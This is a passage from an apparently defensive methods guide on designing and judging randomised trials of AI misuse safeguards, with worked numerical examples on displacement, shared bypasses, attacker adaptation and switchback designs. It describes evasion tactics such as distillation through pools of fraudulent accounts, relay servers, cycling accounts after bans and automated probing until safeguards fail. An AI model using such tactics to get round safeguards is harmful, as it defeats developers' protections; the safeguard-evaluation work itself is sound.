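The most direct route is an operator with accounts in both groups. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its models, meaning they trained their own models on the answers. It counted over 16 million exchanges, or about 690 per account. More than 150,000 came from DeepSeek, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 13 million from MiniMax. A trial that treated these accounts as 24,000 independent participants would have only three, each almost certainly with accounts in both groups.

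Anthropic does not state whether the 24,000 accounts include the reseller's network of more than 20,000 described earlier, so the two figures can't safely be added. When Anthropic bans one of a reseller's accounts, a new one replaces it. If the developer fails to link the two accounts, the replacement could join either group. Ordinary fraudsters use several accounts too. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, in August 2026 OpenAI banned multiple accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations.

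An operator with accounts in both groups can also compare the answers. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe distillers who check the quality of responses for signs of countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when blocked. The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A trial on half the accounts would be a poor test of that safeguard, because the unaltered answers in the control group would expose the altered ones.

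Resellers can also move attackers between groups. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports the security company Team Cymru's findings on "transfer stations", servers that pool AI accounts and sell access to them. Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 of these relays in eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000. In one cluster, over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 addresses per relay. The AI provider sees only the relay. If a relay spreads its customers' requests over accounts in both groups, the trial in effect randomises requests instead of people, and a blocked customer can ask again. Team Cymru could not read the prompts, so it doesn't know how many of these customers intended any misuse beyond gaining access from a blocked region.

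Attackers share tools as well as accounts. Most of the relays run one of two programs that a single developer publishes openly. Other programmers have copied the newer one more than 8,000 times, and its Telegram channel has nearly 7,000 subscribers. An improvement to this software could reach attackers in both groups at once.

Finally, attackers can leave for another provider. The three agencies report that distillers deliberately spread their work over several providers. A large operation can also move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Although MiniMax was moving to a better model rather than away from a safeguard, a blocked operator could presumably move as fast, well within a one-week stage.

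### How displacement inflates the estimate

These cases show that the routes exist, but a developer also needs to know how they affect a trial. Suppose a stage has 2,000 accounts, all belonging to misusers who each make one attempt, and every attempt without the safeguard succeeds. The safeguard stops 40% of attempts, and half of the people it stops try again through control accounts and succeed.

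With an even split, the safeguard stops 400 of 1,000 attempts and 600 succeed. Of the 400 people it stops, 200 move to control accounts, raising successes there from 1,000 to 1,200. The measured reduction is then 50%.

With a 90:10 split, the safeguard stops 720 of 1,800 attempts, and 360 people move to the control group, which has only 200 accounts. Those accounts produce 560 successes, or 2.8 each, compared with 0.6 for each safeguarded account, so the measured reduction is 79%.

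The safeguard is equally effective in both cases. If every account had it and the displaced attackers then left the platform, successful misuse would fall by 40%, from 2,000 to 1,200. While the trial runs, misuse on the platform actually falls by only 10% with an even split and 18% with a 90:10 split.

An adaptive rule would shift the allocation further in response to the larger number. Suppose the developer sets the odds of getting the safeguard by squaring the ratio of the two misuse rates in the latest stage. After the first stage the ratio is 1.2 to 0.6, or 2, so the odds become 4 to 1.

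| Stage | Safeguard share | Safeguard group: successes / accounts | Control group: successes / accounts | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 600 / 1,000 | 1,200 / 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 960 / 1,600 | 720 / 400 | 67% |
| 3 | 90% | 1,080 / 1,800 | 560 / 200 | 79% |

The fourth stage would put 96% of accounts in the safeguard group, and the share would keep rising towards 100%. Without displacement, the same rule would settle at 74% after the first stage. Reserving at least 20% of accounts for the control group would stop the rise at the second row, but the estimate would still be 67% instead of 40%.

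Displacement can make a safeguard that prevents no misuse look effective. If accounts were split evenly and everyone the safeguard stopped succeeded through a control account instead, there would be 600 successes in the safeguard group and 1,400 in the control group. This would look like a 57% reduction, although the total would still be 2,000. A re-randomisation test would not reveal the problem, because it tests whether the safeguard changed any account's outcome, and moving misuse from one account to another does change outcomes.

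If the developer can trace the displaced attackers, it can count each success in the group where the attacker started. In the original example with an even split, the safeguard group then has 800 successes and the control group 1,000, a reduction of 20%. This is still not 40%, because displaced attackers could succeed through control accounts, which would not exist under full deployment. If those attackers would instead succeed at another provider after full deployment, misuse would fall by 40% on the developer's own platform but by only 20% across all providers.

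### A field experiment on displaced crime

No randomised trial has measured how much misuse an AI safeguard displaces, but a large experiment in Bogotá measured the displacement of street crime. In 2016 the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, more municipal services, both or neither (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019, *Place-based interventions at scale*). Streets with doubled patrols got about six police visits a day of roughly 15 minutes each, according to *Micro Places*, a summary by the crime policy research centre CEBCP, which rates the study "Very Rigorous".

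The effects on the treated streets were modest and imprecise, and crime, especially property crime, moved to nearby streets. Blattman and colleagues ruled out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3% from the two policies. They also found suggestive evidence of a 5% fall in homicides and rapes across the city. Comparing the treated streets only with their untreated neighbours would have overstated the patrols' effect, because the neighbours' figures included the displaced crime.

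Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive move elsewhere more easily than crimes of passion. If the same is true of AI misuse, spam and scams would be among the easiest kinds to displace, because people commit them for money. They are also among the kinds for which a developer could best justify a control group. The Bogotá figures don't apply to accounts, though, because an attacker with a second account can switch to it in seconds.

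### When attackers share a bypass

Shared knowledge can add misuse to the safeguard group, whereas displacement adds it to the control group. Suppose attackers compare answers from control and safeguard accounts to work out which wording triggers the safeguard, then post a rewording that gets past it. If half of the people whom the safeguard would have stopped learn the rewording, a trial with an even split of the 2,000 accounts and no displacement would record 800 successes with the safeguard and 1,000 without it, a 20% reduction. Full deployment would leave no control accounts for comparison, so the safeguard would stop 40% of attempts if attackers had no other way of finding the rewording.

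The two errors can cancel out. If shared knowledge lowered the proportion of attempts stopped from 40% to 31%, and half of the people who were stopped moved to control accounts, a trial with an even split would show a reduction of about 40%. That estimate would be correct by luck, and the next change in the assignment odds would make it wrong.

Full deployment can also give attackers more chances to find a bypass than a trial does. Suppose each person the safeguard stops has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a bypass and posting it. If 10% of the 2,000 accounts have the safeguard, it stops 80 people, and the chance that at least one of them posts a bypass is about 8%. If every account has it, it stops 800 people and the chance is 55%. A small trial could therefore overstate how well the safeguard will work after release.

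Imitation causes another error. In *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Trencséni (2026) simulates a social network whose users post more when their friends do. A treatment that makes some people post more also affects their friends in both groups. This indirect effect cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's average from the other's, so the trial measures little more than the direct effect.

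Misuse could spread in a similar way. Suppose each successful misuse leads to half of another on average, because people hear about it and copy it. Preventing one success then prevents 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or two in total. But the copiers are as likely to be in one group as the other, so the difference between the groups includes only the first prevented success. The trial's estimate would be half the number of misuses that full deployment would prevent.

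In Trencséni's main model, running the trial longer doesn't help, because the difference between the groups settles within the first few rounds while the effect of a full launch is still building up. The trial also misses more of the effect when a few people have very many contacts, as they would on a forum where one well-known member's posts reach thousands of others.

### What a partial rollout can reveal

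Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the gap between a trial and a full launch as follows:

bias(ρ) = effect estimated when a share ρ has the treatment − full-deployment effect

In the displacement example, the bias in the percentage reduction is 10 points when half the accounts have the safeguard and 39 points when 90% do.

Zheng and Zhao, of the games platform Roblox, describe two cases in which trials of recommendation systems appeared to underestimate the benefit of a launch. A new thumbnail format had no significant effect in trials but a positive one after launch, perhaps because creators then redesigned their thumbnails to suit it. Changes to a ranking algorithm had small benefits in trials and consistently larger ones after launch. The evidence is limited because Zheng and Zhao give no figures and drift might explain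 some of the later improvement.

They suggest rolling a treatment out in steps, including a period with an even split, and comparing the estimates at each step. In their setting, an estimate that grows with the rollout probably means that the early estimates were too low. Under displacement, it means that the later estimates are too high. With 10% of accounts protected, the example trial would report a 41% reduction, close to the true 40%. Every later estimate would be further from the truth, so a developer who took the growth as good news would be misled.

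A steady estimate doesn't prove safety either. In Trencséni's main model, the trial misses the same part of the effect whatever share of users it treats. Successive steps also happen at different times, so drift can change the estimate between them.

### Assigning linked attackers together

The usual remedy for interference is cluster randomisation, which here means assigning linked accounts as a unit. The clustering formula given earlier shows how much larger the sample must be. How much this reduces interference depends on how many of the links the developer can find.

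In the next table, linking prevents a given share of the moves in the displacement example, and the attackers who can't move give up.

| Moves prevented | Reported reduction at 50:50 | Reported reduction at 90:10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 79% |
| 50% | 45% | 68% |
| 80% | 42% | 56% |
| 95% | 41% | 45% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

Preventing 80% of moves almost removes the error when the split is even, but when the split is 90:10 the trial still overstates the reduction by 16 percentage points. A developer that isn't confident in its links therefore has a strong reason to keep the split close to even.

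LinkedIn's large cluster-randomised trials show how hard interference can be to remove. Su and Yan (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, describe trials that cluster content creators with the people who view their posts. They measure spillover as the share of creators' connections, weighted by past interactions, that cross into the other group. In one version, spillover was 30%. Dropping every creator with more than 20% spillover removed about 85% of creators but reduced overall spillover only to 28.7%, because the dropped creators' viewers still interacted with the creators who remained. Repeatedly dropping the creators with the most spillover and reassigning their viewers brought it below 10%.

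Similarly, leaving a relay's accounts out of the analysis would not stop its customers from using other accounts in the trial. LinkedIn also starts by excluding the creators with the largest networks, typically the top 0.1%. A developer that excluded the largest networks of fraudulent accounts might get a cleaner estimate, but that estimate would not apply to the attackers responsible for much of the misuse.

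LinkedIn also has the advantage of being able to observe the interactions it wants to contain. An AI developer may see shared payment methods, as Anthropic did in DeepSeek's campaign, but it can't see a private chat where attackers swap attack methods, and relays hide who their customers are. Su and Yan check their clusters against a new map of interactions 14 days later. A developer could similarly look for new links between accounts during the trial and report how many cross between the groups, without moving any account after assignment.

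### Varying the share of accounts with the safeguard

In a two-stage design, researchers first randomly assign each of several separate populations a share of members to protect, then randomly choose which members of each population to protect. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) cites a 2008 paper by Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran among the sources of the method.

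Vaccine researchers need such designs because vaccinating some people can protect others. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) defines several effects by comparing a partly vaccinated population with one in which nobody is vaccinated. The same definitions work for misuse. The table gives the average number of successes per account in the displacement example when different shares of accounts are protected.

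| Share with the safeguard | Control accounts | Safeguarded accounts | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| 100% | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The indirect effect compares control accounts in a partly protected population with accounts in the unprotected one. At a 50% share, it is an increase from 1.0 to 1.2, which reveals displacement that a single trial would not show. The total effect compares safeguarded accounts with accounts in the unprotected population, and is a fall from 1.0 to 0.6. The overall effect compares all accounts in the two populations, and is a fall from 1.0 to 0.9.

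In this example the total effect equals the full-deployment effect only because displacement doesn't change the safeguarded accounts' results. If attackers shared bypasses, the two effects would differ. Comparing fully protected populations with unprotected ones avoids this problem, as long as attackers can't move or share methods between populations.

A developer who skips the fully protected populations and extrapolates from the others may misjudge the effect of full deployment. Extrapolation would work in Trencséni's main model, because the average outcome changes in a straight line as the treated share rises. The averages in the table also lie on a straight line up to a treated share of 90%, but extending that line gives 0.8 successes per account at full deployment, and the true figure is 0.6. The extrapolation is wrong because displaced attackers leave only when no control accounts remain.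 In practice they might start to give up earlier, when control accounts become hard to find, and nobody knows at what treated share that would happen.

The hardest part is finding separate populations. Countries may not be separate enough, because people in China reach US models through relays elsewhere. The business customers that build products on a model may be better separated, if their users can't easily switch products. There will also be few populations. With 20 populations and the four shares in the table, only ten would contribute to the comparison between full protection and none, however many accounts they contained.

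The design also restricts adaptive allocation, because the developer has to hold each population's share constant long enough to measure its effect. The developer could still adapt between stages by fully protecting more populations. Some populations would have to remain unprotected for comparison, so the ethical limits on withholding a safeguard are especially important for them.

Clusters that work well for one purpose can be useless for another. Liu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design*, use this model:

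outcome = α + β × (own treatment) + γ × (share of neighbours treated) + error

A participant's own treatment is coded as 1 or 0, and their neighbours are the people linked to them. The full-deployment effect is β + γ, and the spillover effect is γ. If all of a participant's neighbours are in the participant's own cluster, they all get the same treatment as the participant. The trial can then estimate β + γ well but can't separate β from γ. To measure spillover, the developer needs some links between clusters.

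β + γ is enough to decide whether to release the safeguard. A developer that also wants to know how much misuse is moving to control accounts needs γ itself, but this model would describe strong displacement poorly. In the example, displacement adds 0.2 successes per control account when half of accounts are protected. A straight line from zero through that point predicts 0.36 when 90% are protected, but the actual figure is 1.8 because more displaced attackers are sharing fewer control accounts.

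### Links that change during the trial

Clusters also go out of date as attackers open accounts, change resellers and join new forums. *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (Jia, Frazier and colleagues, 2025) analyses a design that forms new clusters at the start of each period and randomly assigns each one to a treatment. Everyone keeps the same treatment until the period ends, even if their contacts change.

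The estimate uses only people who have had the same treatment as all their contacts for the last r rounds, and gives more weight to those for whom this was less likely. If an account and its contacts fall into three independently assigned clusters, the chance that all three have the safeguard is one in eight, as is the chance that none does. The estimate would therefore exclude three quarters of such accounts in that period.

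A longer look-back period r removes more of the influence of earlier treatments, but fewer people qualify. Jia and colleagues prove that the bias is at most e^(−r/t), where t measures how long past treatments matter. If t is two days, looking back six days limits the bias to 5 percentage points, which is too large to be useful when the misuse rate is 1%. Looking back 14 days limits it to 0.09 points, which is small enough for a trial to detect a fall from 1.0% to 0.5%.

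The method assumes that links between people change independently of the treatment. That is reasonable for drivers moving around a city, one of Jia and colleagues' examples. But a blocked attacker may look for someone with a control account, in which case the safeguard itself creates the link. Reassigning clusters each period would also let persistent attackers use the service both with and without the safeguard, even with only one account.

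## Dealing with attackers who adapt to the safeguard

Concurrent controls correct for drift, and assigning linked accounts together limits movement between groups. Neither helps when the safeguard's own effect changes over time, as happened with the new warning on Instagram.

### How the effect changes

Attackers learn which techniques work by trying them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, describes an AI company that sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the company then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. If 1% of the techniques worked, a trial that counted requests and stopped after the test would have measured a 99% block rate, even though the safeguard perhaps stopped very few of the later requests.

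The mix of attackers changes too, because the weaker ones leave. Suppose 100 misusers in the safeguard group each make one attempt a month. The safeguard stops 90% of attempts by the 80 casual misusers and 20% of attempts by the 20 determined ones, so it stops 76 attempts in the first month. The 72 casual misusers it stopped then give up. In the second month the other 28 misusers try again, and the safeguard stops about 11 of them, or 40%.

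Successful misuse in the safeguard group has fallen from 24 to about 17. A control group of the same size would still have 100 successes if every attempt there succeeded, so the reduction has grown from 76% to 83%. The safeguard has not become weaker, and the attackers have not learned anything. An analyst who looked only at accounts that were still active would wrongly conclude that the safeguard was weakening, which is another reason to keep every assigned account in the analysis.

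Deterrence can also reduce the measured effect. If casual misusers hear about the safeguard and stop opening accounts, both groups will contain only determined misusers, and the trial will show a 20% reduction. The comparison leaves out the casual misuse that the safeguard deterred, because that misuse has disappeared from the control group too.

### What developers have reported

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe many actors who changed tactics after enforcement. Anthropic attributes the largest distillation campaign against its models to Alibaba. The campaign used two main pools of fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Google describes actors who automate registration to cycle through accounts. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, OpenAI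 told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade detection.

Some actors prepare for enforcement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes work reports in which one operation planned backup accounts and studied how to avoid detection. Those plans concerned social media platforms, but such an operation could use similar tactics against an AI provider.

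Other attackers return or carry on without the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably Russian, returned after OpenAI had disrupted it. The operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to help plan a covert campaign. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. A trial would have recorded the refusal as a prevented misuse.

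A strong safeguard can also make a capable attacker switch to other models. Anthropic reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu stopped targeting the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Fable model after the safeguards degraded the attacks. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Anthropic model and another US company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

These cases show that attackers adapt, but not how often or how much. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and none of the reports has a control group. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. This may be because weaker attackers left, but the models also improved over that year, and the sample included only cases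 with enough detail to analyse.

Attackers may also adapt before a weekly stage ends. The same Anthropic threat report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. If attackers similarly automated their search for ways around a model's safeguards, a safeguard could lose much of its effect before the first interim analysis.

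### A falling effect behind a good average

Suppose 10,000 accounts arrive each week and misuse in the control group stays at 1.0%. Attackers learn to evade the safeguard, so misuse in the safeguard group rises from 0.2% to 0.8% over four weeks. The first week's results strongly favour the safeguard, so the allocation rule assigns most new accounts to it.

| Week | Safeguard share | Safeguard group: misuses / accounts | Control group: misuses / accounts | Reduction |
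|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 / 5,000 (0.2%) | 50 / 5,000 | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 32 / 8,000 (0.4%) | 20 / 2,000 | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 54 / 9,000 (0.6%) | 10 / 1,000 | 40% |
| 4 | 90% | 72 / 9,000 (0.8%) | 10 / 1,000 | 20% |
| All | | 168 / 31,000 (0.54%) | 90 / 9,000 (1.0%) | 46% |

The reduction is 46% in the pooled data and averages 50% across the four weeks, but the safeguard now prevents only 20% of misuse. The pooled figure is below 50% because the safeguard group grew as the effect shrank.

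The usual correction for drift makes the estimate worse. A stratified analysis with the weights given earlier relies most on the first weeks, when the safeguard worked best, so it gives a 59% reduction. Inverse-probability weighting gives 50%, the correct average for the four weeks, but it doesn't measure the current effect either.

An estimate from the last week's data alone would be right on average but imprecise, because the control group has only about ten misuses that week. The 95% interval around the 20% reduction runs from a 59% reduction to a 55% increase, so we couldn't tell whether the safeguard still halves misuse or has stopped working. Comparing the first week with the last would probably reveal that the effect had shrunk, but comparing the third week with the fourth would not.

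The safeguard group's misuse rate has clearly risen fourfold, but without enough controls the developer can't tell how much of the rise is due to adaptation and how much to drift. An even split throughout would have given 50 misuses in the control group in the last week, and an interval for the safeguard's effect from a 47% reduction to a 21% increase, which is better but still inconclusive. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.0% to 0.8% requires about 35,000 accounts per group, or seven weeks of traffic, and the effect could change again in that time.

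### Average, current and long-run effects

The developer can ask about three different effects, and each suits a different decision.

**The average effect** is the reduction over the whole trial, 50% in the example. It describes how much misuse the safeguard would have prevented over those four weeks if every account had received it and attackers had adapted at the same speed.

**The current effect** is the reduction now, which is 20% in the example. It matters most to a developer deciding whether to patch or replace the safeguard this week.

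**The long-run effect** is the reduction once attackers have fully responded to a safeguard applied to everyone. It matters most for a permanent release, and a four-week trial may not reveal it. In the example, the effect could settle at 20% or fall to zero in the fifth week, and full deployment could speed up the decline.

Fitting a straight line to the four weekly estimates would use more of the data than taking the last week alone. But this method requires a steady decline, and a bypass posted on a forum could end most of the effect in a day.

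### The price of knowing the current effect

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, calculate what an experimenter must give up to keep an up-to-date estimate. Old observations go out of date, so every group needs fresh ones, including groups that look worse. This cost remains even if the same option is best throughout. For K groups and a confidence interval of width w, the extra loss is roughly proportional to:

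(K / w²) × [1 + (L / w)^(1/β)]

L and β limit how fast the outcomes can change. If β is 1, L is the largest change possible over the whole trial at a constant speed. In the worked example, misuse in the safeguard group rises by about 0.6 percentage points. For an interval 0.4 points wide, the term in brackets is 1 + 0.6/0.4 = 2.5, so the cost of tracking the effect is about two and a half times what it would be if nothing changed. Halving the interval's width multiplies the cost by up to eight when the outcomes change quickly, compared with four when they are stable.

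Sahu and Wells propose TRACE, a method that divides the trial into blocks. Each block starts with a fixed number of observations from every group, and an adaptive rule assigns the rest. For the interval above, their formula requires over 16 million accounts per group in each of 48 blocks, because the guarantee holds however rare or common the outcome is.

An adaptive version stops reserving observations for a group once that group's estimate is precise enough. When misuse is near 1% and the developer predicts that rate accurately, the main term in the required sample size falls by a factor of about 70. The required sample is still far larger than the example's 40,000 accounts. Sahu and Wells used 300,000 observations in their main simulation and aimed for intervals 20 to 40 percentage points wide, which would be too wide to be useful for a misuse rate of 1%.

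The guarantee also depends on a known limit on the speed of change. Sahu and Wells prove that an experimenter who keeps losses low can't always learn this limit from the data, because the neglected groups provide too little information to rule out sudden changes. Their model also assumes that outcomes change independently of what the experimenter assigns, which is false when attackers react to the allocation. TRACE is therefore more useful as a general approach than as a formula. A developer can follow that approach by reserving some control accounts in every stage, however well the safeguard seems to be doing.

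### When the developer patches the safeguard

If the developer patches the safeguard during the trial, the result is an average over versions that depends on how often new ones come out. Suppose each version reduces misuse by 80% in its first week and loses 20 points each week after that. The average reduction is 70% if the developer releases a version every two weeks, but 50% if it releases one every four weeks. If a dedicated team patches the safeguard during the trial and then moves to another project, the result will overstate how well the safeguard works in the following months. One solution is to define the treatment as a maintenance policy that the developer intends to continue, such as weekly retraining on newly discovered attacks.

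Measuring the effect of a single patch takes another randomised comparison. Suppose misuse in the safeguard group falls from 0.6% in the week before a patch to 0.4% in the week after. If misuse would have risen to 0.8% under the old version, the patch prevented 0.4 percentage points of misuse, twice the observed fall. Keeping some randomly chosen accounts on the old version would make it possible to estimate this effect, but it would also leave a known weakness open. That is acceptable only for misuse mild enough to justify a control group.

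### When behaviour depends on the allocation rule

Attackers can respond to how a developer assigns a safeguard as well as to the safeguard itself. Munro (2022), in *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic*, studies treatments that depend on people's observed behaviour. For instance, a shop that sends coupons to hesitant buyers gives other customers a reason to look hesitant. The assignment rule therefore changes the mix of people who show a given behaviour, so the treatment's average effect on them depends on the rule.

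Attackers usually want to avoid the treatment. Suppose a trial assigns a safeguard at random and finds that it works best on accounts with high risk scores. If the developer then applies it only to those accounts, attackers have a reason to keep their scores low, and the trial's estimate no longer applies. Munro shows that an ordinary randomised trial doesn't provide enough information to find the best rule for deciding whom to treat when people adapt to the rule. He proposes testing a sequence of whole rules instead. He also finds that the best rule sometimes assigns treatment partly at random, because people gain less from changing their behaviour when it doesn't fully determine whether they are treated. A developer could likewise apply the safeguard to some randomly chosen accounts with low scores.

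The same problem undermines the guarantees that come with many adaptive rules. These guarantees usually limit regret, the extra loss from learning during the trial instead of using the best option from the start. Let Xₜ be the option that the developer uses in round t, y a fixed alternative, and fₜ the resulting misuse, which can depend on every choice so far. Ordinary regret is the expected value of:

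Σ [fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)]

For each round, this formula changes only the latest choice and keeps the history that the developer's real choices produced. As Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out, that comparison describes an impossible situation, in which attackers react to one series of choices while the developer secretly makes another. They propose policy regret, which also changes the history:

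Σ [fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(y, …, y)]

Suppose a developer can choose between safeguards A and B. If it uses A in the first round, attackers build a tool that defeats both safeguards from then on. If it uses B, they never build it. Once the developer has started with A, both safeguards fail equally in every later round, so ordinary regret is zero. Policy regret is large, because using B throughout would have prevented all the later misuse.

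Arora and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no rule can guarantee low policy regret against attackers with unlimited memory. A rule that has a 50% chance of choosing A first has an expected policy regret of about half the worst possible total, however long the trial runs. They add that a rule can achieve low ordinary regret by "cheating", that is, by provoking a reaction so bad that every alternative looks equally poor.

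The developer can guarantee a limit on regret if attackers respond only to the last m rounds. To do this, the developer takes an ordinary adaptive rule, keeps each choice in place for a batch of more than m rounds, and gives the rule only the batch's average result. With a few options to choose from, regret then grows as about T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, instead of about the square root of T. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) finds that T^(2/3) is also the attainable rate when the only complication is a cost for switching between options.

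With a million accounts, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or one percentage point per account before multiplying by constants that grow with m. If the misuse rate is about 1%, that guarantee is too loose to be useful. The batches would also have to be very long. If attackers respond to the last two weeks and 10,000 accounts arrive each week, more than 20,000 accounts in a row would need the same assignment. The trial would in effect switch the whole service between options, with no concurrent controls.

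The long-run effect has a precise meaning if attackers have limited memory. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) models an opponent that reacts in a fixed way to the last m policies, so its response settles once a policy has been in place for m periods. Under that assumption, the developer could measure the long-run effect by waiting m periods. Real attackers may never settle, because their tools improve and they don't forget a bypass that works.

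### What a re-randomisation test still establishes

Once attackers react to the assignments, a re-randomisation test can't show that the safeguard reduced misuse overall. But the test still has its stated false-positive rate when no assignment affects any account's outcome, so a small p-value is good evidence that the safeguard changed some outcomes.

In the worked example, the p-value for the whole trial would be tiny, mostly because of the first two weeks, and it would still be very small if the safeguard had stopped working completely in the third. To test whether the safeguard still works, the developer can keep the earlier assignments fixed and re-randomise only the accounts that arrived in the last week. With 10 misuses among 1,000 control accounts and 72 among 9,000 with the safeguard, the one-sided p-value is about 30%, and the test can't make up for having so few control accounts.

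### Switching the whole service on and off

In a switchback experiment, the developer turns the safeguard on for everyone in some periods and off for everyone in others, in a random order. Attackers can't move to a control account during the same period, because every account gets the same treatment. But this also means there are no concurrent controls, so a wave of attempts in one period can look like an effect of the safeguard. The number of periods also limits the evidence, however many accounts there are. If the safeguard is on for two weeks out of four, only six orders are possible, so a re-randomisation test can't give a p-value below 1/6 (about 17%). If it is on for six weeks out of 12, there are 924 possible orders.

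**Strategic waiting** exaggerates the safeguard's measured effect. Suppose misusers would normally make 1,000 attempts a week and the safeguard stops 40% of them. If 30% of misusers who arrive in a safeguarded week wait for an unprotected one, the safeguarded week has 700 attempts and 420 successes, while the next week has 1,300 successes. The developer would report a 68% reduction rather than 40%.

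*Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (Wu, Johari and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same behaviour among shoppers who wait for a discount. In its simplest model, the shop offers a discount in each period with probability q, and γ measures patience, from 0 for a buyer who won't wait to nearly 1 for one who hardly minds waiting. A simple comparison overestimates the response to a small price change by a factor of 1 + qγ/(1 − γ), even if the shop can tell which buyers have waited. If half of the periods have a discount and γ is 0.9, the estimate is 5.5 times the true response, or 11 times if the shop can't identify the buyers who waited.

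Wu and colleagues prove that data from only two prices can't show the true response, however long the experiment runs, because impatient buyers who care a lot about price produce the same data as patient buyers who care less. Adding a third price, with twice the discount, lets the shop estimate the distortion and subtract it, although the corrected estimate can be less precise. This works for small steps on a continuous scale, so a developer could try it with three blocking thresholds, but it would not work for a safeguard that is either on or off.

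**Carryover** occurs when one period's treatment affects later periods. Suppose a safeguard halves misuse from 100 cases a week to 50, partly by banning accounts. If the bans also limit misuse to 80 cases in the next week without the safeguard, comparing the two weeks gives a reduction of 37.5% instead of 50%.

*Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (Yu, Ma and Liu, 2025) assumes that outcomes depend only on treatments from the current period and a limited number of earlier ones. Under this assumption, the developer can space out the switches and use only outcomes that follow a long enough run of the same treatment. If effects last two weeks and the developer switches every three weeks, only the last week of each block is usable, so a 24-week experiment would provide eight usable weeks.

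If the developer underestimates how long carryover lasts, the weeks it keeps will still be affected by the previous treatment. Yu and colleagues offer a method for identifying the length of carryover, but the design still fails if attackers keep a bypass permanently, because no gap between periods would make them as inexperienced as they were at the start.

Yu and colleagues propose a design in which the share of individuals treated in each period is chosen at random from two values, such as 20% and 80%, before individuals are assigned. Because the treatment is never fully on or off, every period has concurrent controls. The design also shows whether the share itself affects misuse, without needing several separate populations. Attackers can still wait, so it suits safeguards that they can't easily detect.

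### Keeping a control group after release

A simpler way to track how attackers adapt is to release the safeguard but withhold it from a small random group of accounts for months. The next table assumes 10,000 new accounts a week, with misuse rates of 1.0% in the control group and 0.5% among accounts with the safeguard.

| Control share | Extra misuses in 13 weeks | 95% interval for the reduction after 4 weeks | After 13 weeks |
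|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 21% to 68% | 35% to 61% |
| 10% | 65 | 30% to 65% | 40% to 59% |
| 20% | 130 | 35% to 62% | 42% to 57% |

A 5% control group is enough to show within three months whether the safeguard still has a substantial effect, and it leads to about 33 misuses. It can't show what happened in any particular week. A developer that needs to notice a collapse in the effect within a month would want a control group closer to 20%, and a developer of a smaller service may have to wait longer for results.

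Existing accounts should keep their assignments, but some new accounts should join the control group each week. Otherwise the control group would contain only old accounts, and after a few months the comparison would mix the effect of the safeguard with the effect of account age. Attackers may also learn which old accounts lack the safeguard and buy or share them, which would raise misuse in the control group and make the safeguard look better than it is.

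The developer can learn more by delaying the safeguard for another random group. Suppose misuse among safeguarded accounts was 0.2% at launch. Three months later, it is 0.8% among accounts that have had the safeguard since launch and 0.5% among accounts of the same age that just received it. If misuse in the control group has stayed at 1.0%, the 0.3-point gap probably reflects what attackers learned from their own experience with the safeguard. The other 0.3 points of the increase would come from causes that also affect newly protected accounts, such as shared methods or a tougher mix of attackers. Better patches could reverse that part of the increase for everyone, but the developer would need to keep the control group to find out.

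## Writing the protocol and judging a finished trial

A developer should settle all these choices before the first account joins the trial. Otherwise it could pick the outcome or the stopping point that makes the safeguard look best, perhaps without meaning to. The hypothetical protocol below is for a classifier that blocks requests for help with fraud, such as fake invoices. Most fraud is mild enough to justify a control group, but requests that threaten an identifiable person stay out of the trial, and the developer blocks them in both groups.

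### A worked protocol

The numbers rest on five assumptions, which a developer should replace with figures from its own logs:

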